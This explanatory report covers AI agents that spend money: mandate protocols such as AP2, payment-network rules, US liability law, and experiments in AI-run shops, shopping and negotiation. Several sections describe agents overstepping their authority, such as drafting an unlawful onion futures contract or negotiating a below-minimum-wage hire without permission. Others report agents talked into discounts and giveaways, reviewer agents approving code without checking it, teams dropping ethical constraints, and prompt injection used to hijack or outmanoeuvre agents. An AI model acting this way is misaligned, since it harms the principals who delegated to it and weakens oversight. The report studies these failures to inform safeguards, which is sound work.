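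AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text, such as text on a web page, hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface may not use a language model, and ordinary deterministic code must do all the checking. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from the cart's contents that changes if the contents do. If a hijacked agent swapped in a $900 pair after the user had confirmed, the merchant's check in step 6 would fail.

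If the user will be absent, she approves limits in open mandates before any cart exists. In the sample purchase, these mandates permit one pair of a particular model from one named merchant for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Later the agent fills a cart, the merchant signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive the closed mandates together with the user's limits and check that the closed mandates comply. If either cannot tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error and have the user approve the finished cart.

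| Record | Signer, user present | Signer, user absent | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Merchant | Merchant | The merchant offered these goods at this price |
| Open mandates | None needed | User | The user approved these limits for this agent |
| Closed checkout mandate | User | Agent | The signer accepted this cart |
| Closed payment mandate | User | Agent | The signer accepted this charge to this card |
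| Receipts | Merchant and processor | Merchant and processor | Each accepted or rejected the mandate it received |

The first arrangement adds less to existing practice than the second, which is automated execution. AP2's designers accept that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the first.

In one variant of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs for the user after its own app has obtained her consent. This makes the signature weaker evidence than it looks, because if she later has a dispute with that company, the main evidence of what she approved comes from the company itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the combined records as evidence of what the user and each company saw, and leaves others to decide how to use them to resolve a dispute.

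### What a mandate can contain

An open checkout mandate can list the permitted merchants, products and quantities. An open payment mandate can set a minimum and maximum for each payment, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. It can also restrict which cards the agent may use, whom it may pay and between which dates. The checking software marks each limit as passed or failed, and a limit it doesn't recognise counts as failed. Developers may add new kinds of limit if they also specify exactly how to test them.

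A total budget is harder to enforce than a cap on one payment, because someone has to add up the earlier payments. If an agent with a $1,000 budget makes two payments of $600 through different companies, each company may see only one acceptable payment. In September 2026 EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, invited comments on a draft framework that addresses this. Under the draft, companies could use shared "Intent Services" to look up what the consumer authorised and update the status of that authorisation across several purchases.

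Google's designers give the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price and number of tickets are easy to write as limits, but "close to the main stage" can be tested only if someone turns it into a list of acceptable seats. The first version of AP2 had a mandate that could include criteria such as refundability, as well as the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. Version 0.2 defines no limit for either, although the agent must still tell the user how it understands the request before she signs.

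### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for "dots", its personal AI agents. The user saves a card once, then reviews the merchant, items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that access is limited to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible US cards. The approval covers only the payment, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* relays OpenAI's warning that approval doesn't guarantee the order went through.

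The Wallet therefore requires approval in the strict sense, since no purchase goes ahead by default, and it records each approval. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects to loosen this arrangement eventually by letting users approve purchases in advance within spending limits, product categories or time periods. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa similarly expected most agent purchases to need the consumer's consent at first.

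According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, Visa also requires companies that provide buying agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the scope of what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has issued its own rules or guidance. With Google, it has also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of what users authorised their agents to do, which The Paypers describes as compatible with AP2. Following the networks' rules probably protects a provider from network fines, but customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

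### Authorised, delivered and unwanted

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

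The three mistakes differ in how easily a mandate could have prevented them. If the family named the weekend, the date is simple to record and check against a ticket. AP2's date window applies to the payment rather than the journey, however, so a developer would have to add a limit on travel dates. "Nothing non-refundable without asking me", Wagman's example of a useful instruction, can also be checked if the merchant's signed cart includes its refund terms.

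The hotel is harder. Suppose the family would pay up to $15 for each minute it saves on the way to the beach, and the agent can choose between three hotels:

| Hotel | Price | Minutes to the beach | Price plus $15 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,400 | 40 | $2,000 |
| B | $1,800 | 5 | $1,875 |
| C | $1,000 | 12 | $1,180 |

All three options fit the $5,000 budget, so the budget doesn't stop the agent from booking A. A second limit of ten minutes from the beach would rule out A, but also C, which the family would like best. Limits only permit or forbid purchases. To trade price against distance, the agent needs to know how much the family would pay to be a minute closer to the beach, and the family may not know that until it sees the options.

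Even if the mandate stated the $15 rate, a merchant or card company could not check whether the agent overlooked hotel C, because it sees only the finished cart. It could check only whether hotel A scores above some threshold. AP2's designers claim only that the limits cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. This family could still spend up to $5,000 on a trip it cannot take.

CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. As far as the published account shows, the agent had no suitable spending limit. Andrew Lee, who founded the company that makes the agent, said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.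 A firm limit of, say, $1,000 would have prevented the commitment if the agent could not override it. Spending limits work well against this kind of mistake, where any price above a certain figure is unacceptable however good the purchase is.

Requiring a human to approve each payment would catch some of these errors. The family would probably notice the wrong weekend if the approval screen showed the travel dates. They would be less likely to notice the hotel's distance from the beach, because the screen might show only the hotel's name and price. If they approved the flights first, they would also be committed to the trip before seeing the hotel.

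### Who bears the loss in the United States

The law on payments mostly settles disputes between a customer and her bank. The Mondaq alert sets out three bodies of rules, which depend on how the agent paid:

| Payment | Rules | When the customer's bank may treat it as hers |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | She gave the agent her credentials, even if it then went beyond what she wanted |
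| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Regulations E and Z are federal, and all 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly the same form. An agent has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe it has the principal's permission, so a card payment can count as authorised even if the agent ignored a private instruction. Under Article 4A, a payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer has a better case if she had already told the bank she was withdrawing the agent's access, or if the bank broke its own security procedure.

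If the family paid for its flights from a bank account, it therefore cannot recover the loss from the bank. If it paid by credit card, it can try to dispute the charge under Regulation Z, which covers goods or services that the consumer did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. The claim looks weak, because the airline supplied the ticket that the agent ordered. But a consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe it as a failed delivery. If the card issuer credits her account, the merchant bears the loss in practice, and a merchant with too many of these disputes risks penalties or losing its payment processor. Large merchants can shift some of this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

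None of these rules settles whether the family can recover its money from the company that provided the agent. Courts must rely on common-law principles and the facts of each case, including what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that meets every requirement the user stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. She could argue that a ticket has to be usable, even though she never said so. The provider could reduce such disputes by showing her the terms of every purchase before buying, but then its product would save her less work.

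The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would improve the records but wouldn't determine who bears the loss. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. In the shirt case, there could still be no link between the shop's record and the agent provider's.

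### Why agency law fits software badly

Lawyers have dealt with disobedient and disloyal agents for centuries. Under the common law of agency, someone who acts for another person is a fiduciary and must put that person's interests first. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines this law with the economics of principals and agents to identify what can go wrong when the agent is an AI system. The user has less information than the agent about what it is doing, has to leave it some discretion, and can't be sure it serves her interests.

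Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are allowed, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. A human employee would already have some sense of these limits and would fear being fired or sued.

Principals have traditionally used incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control human agents. Kolt argues that all three might fail with AI agents, because people can't interpret their decisions and they act at unprecedented speed and scale. A commission won't change a program's behavior unless someone has built it to pursue commissions. A manager can question a human buyer about an odd purchase, but she can't question an AI agent about each of the thousands it might make in a day, and the agent's explanation may not match what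 caused its choice. By the time a court awards damages for a mistake, the agent may have repeated it for many other users, and it has no money to pay the damages.

AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than human buyers. A company can test an agent on thousands of simulated purchases before releasing it, which no employer can do with a new buyer. Signed mandates also record each purchase more exactly than most people would remember it, though they are much more useful for finding breaches of a stated limit than for judging poor choices within the limits.

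Lawmakers can direct incentives and enforcement at the company that provides the agent, because the company responds to money. Kolt favours new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and assign liability for it. Wagman adds a duty of loyalty, like the obligations financial regulators place on brokers and advisers. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that earned fees or advertising money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that its users couldn't see.

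### Three rules for allocating the loss

The simplest rule is that the user pays for the agent's mistakes, because she chose the agent and wrote the instruction. This gives her good reason to write precise instructions and limit what the agent can spend. But she can't fix the agent's software, and its provider loses only reputation and future business when the agent gets something wrong.

Making the provider pay for the agent's mistakes gives it a reason to fix the software, but also gives users a reason to write vague instructions and to blame the agent for purchases they merely regret. A provider that fears such claims may raise its prices or ask for approval so often that the agent saves the user little effort.

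The third rule assigns the loss to the "cheapest avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose one booking in a hundred falls on the wrong weekend and each mistake costs $1,500, for an expected loss of $15 per booking. If checking the dates would take $2 worth of the user's time, while the provider could compare them automatically for 10 cents, the provider should pay. For the hotel, the user could have typed "within walking distance of the beach" with a few cents' worth of effort. The provider might spend far more asking every customer about dozens of such preferences, so the user should pay for that mistake.

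On these figures, the third rule gives the best incentives in both cases, but someone has to work out who the cheapest avoider was. Doing that for every unwanted $30 shirt would cost more than the shirt. Wagman therefore suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, as the card industry did with its liability shift when it introduced chips. The party that had not adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade.

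A comparable rule for agents might make the provider pay for losses when the agent broke a term of the signed mandate, and make the user pay for losses caused by anything she left out. Records from a protocol like AP2 would make many of these disputes quick to settle. However, under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs, so the agent's provider would gain from keeping the list of terms short. The rule would probably also need to set minimum contents for the mandate, such as dates and refund terms for travel.

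American Express, as the card issuer, plans to voluntarily cover eligible customers for charges caused by the errors of registered agents, provided that the agent sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. The customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. According to ABC Money, a claim may also fail if the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. On those terms, the family might recover the cost of flights on the wrong weekend if its instructions named the dates, but probably not the cost of a hotel if it had only asked for a "really nice" one.

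Wagman doubts that private standards alone will settle who is liable, because each company now writing them would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

### Whether a platform may refuse the agent

A website may refuse to deal with an agent even when the user's mandate is valid. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon bar agents from making purchases. Other sites block them by accident, because their fraud defences were built to stop automated checkouts. AP2 doesn't resolve this, because it lets merchants decide which agents to trust.

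Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should control this choice. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She can revoke it at any time, and the proxy acts under her identity and can do only what she could do by hand. The right would not let an agent scrape a site, defeat its security checks or ignore its traffic limits.

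Their model has a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which invests before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up her workflow, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds its security and infrastructure. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

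Suppose an agent would create gains of 120, but the provider must first spend 45 to adapt it. If the platform can refuse the agent, all three parties (user, provider and platform) must agree, and each receives 40. The provider expects to receive less than it spends, so it does not invest. Economists call this problem hold-up. Now suppose the user has a protected right to delegate, and she and the provider could earn 60 without the platform's cooperation. The platform's share then falls to 20 and the other two receive 50 each, so the provider invests.

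The protected right creates a different problem, because some of the harm from automation falls on others. Suppose a security measure costs the provider 3 and prevents harm of 20, of which the provider would bear only 2. The provider saves money by leaving the measure out, while the platform and its other customers bear the remaining 18.

Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation". The platform may refuse an agent that fails verifiable standards for user authorisation, security, auditing, data use and traffic, but it may not refuse one that meets them merely because it is automated. In the example, the provider would now pay for both the adaptation and the security measure, because its share of 50 exceeds their total cost of 48.

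Because the margin is only 2, an expensive certificate could easily bring back the original problem. A platform that wanted to keep agents out would have reason to push for demanding standards. The scheme also works only if the certifier can measure the risks reasonably well. Zhang and Xu's simulations are illustrations, not estimates of any actual dispute, and no single regime does best in all of them. A user's right to delegate does better where most of the value comes from the user and her agent, as it may in comparison shopping. Platform control does better where the main danger is to other people, as on a social network where an agent reading one user's messages also reads what her friends wrote.

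## How AI agents have used the economic authority they were given

Mandates and liability rules exist because an agent might spend money badly. Since 2025, several experiments have let agents set prices, buy goods and negotiate, providing some evidence of what goes wrong. An agent may judge badly even when its goal is clear and everyone it deals with is honest. Its instructions may also omit something the principal cares about, or a customer or supplier may manipulate it. Better models and human approval help with some of these problems much more than with others.

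### A shop run by Claude

The best-documented case is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a Claude model ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. A second phase followed later that year, and in 2026 Andon Labs opened its own shop, Andon Market, on a San Francisco street corner.

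| | Office shop, phase one | Office shop, phase two | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its opening in April 2026 |
| What the agent decided | Stock, prices, restocking, replies to customers | The same, later in three cities | Products, prices, decor, hiring, shifts |
| What humans kept | Physical work and the supply of goods | Physical work and approval of every purchase | The lease, help with permits, formal employment and pay |
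| Financial result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Still losing money in September 2026 |

In phase one, the agent lost money largely by selling too cheaply. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others requested metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from selling a large batch of these cubes for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods over Slack. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. The agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

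The agent also passed up a profitable sale. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It showed poor judgement with both the cubes and the soft drink. Customers partly manipulated it into giving the discounts, although Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to their requests.

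Anthropic's report on phase two, *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models and better tools. The inventory system now showed what the agent had paid for each item, and the agent could collect a customer's money before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting either. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but its quotes were more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counts the required research among its most effective changes. But it is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the model improved over the same period and employees had begun to tire of haggling.

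Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave the revenue away in another form. It refused more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Separating the agent that proposes a decision from the agent that ratifies it is consistent with Fama and Jensen's argument, but both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed custom merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work was part of the reason.

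The shopkeeper could not pay for anything itself, so a human had to approve each purchase, but this check did not cover other commitments, such as contracts and job offers. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of onions for January, the manager agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan only because another employee knew about the law. The shopkeeper also began negotiating to hire an employee to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

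Anthropic later handed the agent to *Wall Street Journal* reporters for a tougher test, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

### A shop with a lease and employees

Luna, the AI agent at Andon Market, had a corporate credit card and few constraints. Its founders told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna found painters online, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

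Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, although it persuaded one of its two employees to come in at the last minute. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder before it dismissed the worker. The office shopkeeper of 2025 had kept notes because its full history was too long for the model to process at once. More than a year later, Luna still had trouble keeping track of its own decisions over several months.

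By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Half of that would cover the rent of $7,500 a month under a three-year lease, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders signed the lease and didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September that it was still losing money. These losses are weak evidence about Luna's judgement without a similar shop run by a person for comparison. The empty rota on opening day is stronger evidence, because a competent manager would have avoided it.

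A single shop also provides only one trial. Andon Labs can run its simulated vending business, VendingBench, hundreds of times with the same model, as Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes, but the simulation has no real customers to invent new tricks.

### Choosing from a page of products

Controlled experiments can isolate a single decision. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose products from a mock shopping site. No human approved the choices, and no real money was at stake. The experimenters randomly varied features such as a product's position on the page and its labels to measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

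One study used a standard model of choice in which every product *i* on the page has a score, uᵢ. The agent picks product *i* with probability e^(uᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(uⱼ) over all products *j* on the page, so adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^b. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to the score, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. The label would therefore raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

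The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last row follows from the study's estimates of price sensitivity.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price lower by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

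All three models tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products. But the shop's endorsement influenced Gemini 2.5 Flash so strongly that an endorsed seller could charge 138% more and keep the same chance of selling, which might not suit a principal who wanted a good price.

Agents have less reason to favour a product for its position than for an endorsement, because moving a product up the page doesn't make it better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less swayed by the endorsement. So the endorsement swayed them partly because their instructions were incomplete, which a principal can fix, while the position bias was a fault in their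 judgement that simple instructions didn't remove.

Sellers can exploit such habits. The experimenters told another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features, which is closer to good advertising than to fraud. Three quarters of the tests showed no statistically significant change, but rewriting a mousepad listing raised its share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buying model. Someone asked to approve the mousepad would see a decent product at a plausible price, with no sign that the agent had passed over a better one because of the wording.

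These models are now old. A later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that agents had improved on simple tasks with one clearly best product, but strong position biases persisted and varied between model versions. A model update could also drastically change sellers' market shares. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection less for agents than for people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. A person who takes the shopping back from an agent would therefore bring their own position bias, which would probably be stronger than the agent's when deciding which products to look at.

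### Agents that bargain with each other

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which both consumers and businesses have agents, which find one another, ask questions, negotiate and complete purchases. Researchers can use it to compare competing offers by how much they benefit the consumer and to test how easily the agents can be manipulated. The consumers and businesses are synthetic, so the data determine what each consumer wants.

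Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents trading real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The employees exchanged the goods from only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

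Three further runs were only for research. In two of the four runs, a random half of the participants had agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, while the rest had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. Across the runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The buyer's saving was about a fifth of the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

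People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. They couldn't see what a better agent would have got for them, and an approval screen wouldn't have shown them either. The sample was small and self-selected, and everyone was dealing with colleagues, so a market with professional sellers could be much less friendly. But Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a separate study that also found wide differences in agents' negotiating skill.

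Participants could tell their agents how to behave, but Anthropic found that asking for aggressive bargaining had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. In *Agentic Interactions*, however, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) matched agents with different counterparties and found that the identity of the person who designed an agent mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The designers' gender and personality helped to explain the outcomes even though the agents had no information about these traits, and some patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators.

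The two results can be reconciled. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person before the agent's instructions were final, which probably evened out differences in how well people could write them. Imas, Lee and Misra found that people vary significantly in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's real objective. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes their term for a related danger, "specification hazard". A buyer who writes poor instructions can therefore lose money even when using the same model as a buyer who writes good ones.

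*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international contest between negotiating agents in which warm agents tended to reach more deals and get more out of them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* reports that prompt injection could also be highly effective against another AI. An agent can win this way without making a better offer, and its opponent's principal may see only the agreed price.

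### Teams that drop a constraint

A firm may also split a job among several agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with single agents on twelve business tasks. The agents had full control of their output, and no human reviewed it before it was scored, but nobody put it into practice.

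Ten tasks, each inspired by a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company, required a consulting proposal. One client was a regional bank that wanted to expand and raise its profit margins. A real lender had pursued those goals through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks required software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and fake stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

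On average, the teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. For the proposals, a grading model scored ethics from 1 to 7 based on how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on this scale. Some of them had refused the work, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. For the software, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

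Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. A manager agent divided the job into parts, and requirements it didn't write into those parts tended to be lost. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, whereas a single agent worked on the whole problem. Some agents on the consulting teams objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the code without checking it against their own work.

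The furniture maker could run into this if it asked a team of agents to cut packaging costs without using suppliers that break labour law. The manager agent might pass on only "find the cheapest cardboard", and the agent comparing prices would do that. The original goal was adequate, but the instruction that reached the second agent left out the condition about labour law.

With a newer model, teams of agents scored almost as well on ethics as single agents in some tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5 for the consulting proposals, and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis program. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made teams and single agents more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.142. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because its single agents scored as poorly as its teams. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the task,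 and a firm can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent.

### What approval and better models can fix

Human approval works best when the reviewer can see the mistake in the proposed action. In Project Deal, one employee's agent, working only from a short interview, bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would have rejected the purchase immediately if asked to approve it. The badly located hotel in Wagman's example would be harder to catch.

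An approver who saw the cost next to the price could easily have stopped many of the office shop's pricing mistakes. But approvers can't catch missed opportunities, because those involve no action to approve. This happened when the agent ignored the $100 offer for soft drinks, and it happens whenever a shopping agent fails to inspect a good product.

When a team of agents does the work, a person's ability to spot harm depends on what they review. Shen and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 74 finished proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The teams' proposals got an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for those of single agents. People without special training could therefore see the difference when they had the whole proposal and were told to look for harm. Someone approving the team's tasks one at a time would have seen a web search, a cost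 estimate and a draft, none of which looks harmful alone.

Customers tend to manipulate AI agents through many small requests. The office shop's AI manager ruled on more than 900 pleas for leniency. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken a person at least 15 hours, and a minute may be too short to check whether a customer's story is true. A fixed rule against selling below cost would have prevented some of the losses without anyone reading the requests, but it would also have blocked a sensible clearance sale.

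Newer models have improved most visibly at simple judgement. The office shop largely stopped making weekly losses, with help from its new tools, and shopping agents got better at finding a product that was clearly the best. Better models alone can't supply a preference the principal never expressed, though a better agent could ask about it before buying.

The evidence on manipulation is harder to apply to shops. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic makes strong claims about its newer agents' resistance to prompt injection. Those claims rest on an outside evaluation in July 2026 that tested coding agents in 72 attack scenarios. But the employees who wiped out the office shop's profit margins mostly asked for discounts, and an agent can be very good at ignoring hidden instructions and still agree to a discount when a customer asks.

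## When people let an agent act without asking them

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has become better than the company's buyer at choosing box suppliers. The buyer may still insist on approving every order because she doubts that the agent is better, likes making the decision, or worries that her boss will blame her if an order she never saw goes wrong. The firm needs to know which reason applies, because a record of good purchases might settle her doubts but would do little to ease her fear of blame.

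All three reasons lead to the same refusal, so they are hard to tell apart in everyday behaviour. Experimenters can separate them by setting up choices in which only one is likely to matter.

### Doubt after seeing an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied people who choose a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

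Before the paid round, one group saw the results of the model's predictions for 15 students. Another group saw the results of their own predictions, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, with $1 paid for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model's predictions were worth $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38.

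People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across all five experiments, people who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. The pattern also appeared when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which the humans' errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

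People held the model to a stricter standard than themselves, though it isn't unreasonable to lose some confidence in a model that misses by 23 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who hadn't. Seeing human forecasters make larger errors significantly reduced confidence in them in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

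Participants chose for themselves and had no boss to answer to, so fear of blame probably played little part. In the last experiment, 354 participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so neither option gave them control over the forecasts. Seeing the model's results still made them less willing to choose it, so doubt about quality is enough to produce the aversion. They were more willing to bet on the model than participants in the first experiment, who would have had to give up their own predictions. This only hints that control matters too, because the comparison is between separate experiments.

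### What a small adjustment changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model's predictions when they can change them. Participants predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and learned in advance that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

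Another experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest permitted change | Share choosing the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

A change of 2 percentiles can barely correct a prediction that misses by 17.5, so people's wish to fix the model's mistakes does not easily explain the extra 21 percentage points. People seem to have cared more about having some control over the result than about the amount.

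A small limit on changes also helps the employer. Suppose people working alone miss by 25 percentiles on average, and the model misses by 17.5. If 47% of people use the unchanged model, the average error is 0.47 × 17.5 + 0.53 × 25, or about 21.5. Changes that average 1.33 percentiles can add at most 1.33 to the model's average error. If 68% use the model with those changes, the overall error is at most 0.68 × 18.83 + 0.32 × 25, or about 20.8, so the firm gains even if every change is for the worse. With the 10-percentile limit, the overall error in the same worst case is 23.2, so the firm could lose. In the experiment, all three groups that could adjust the model did better than the group that couldn't.

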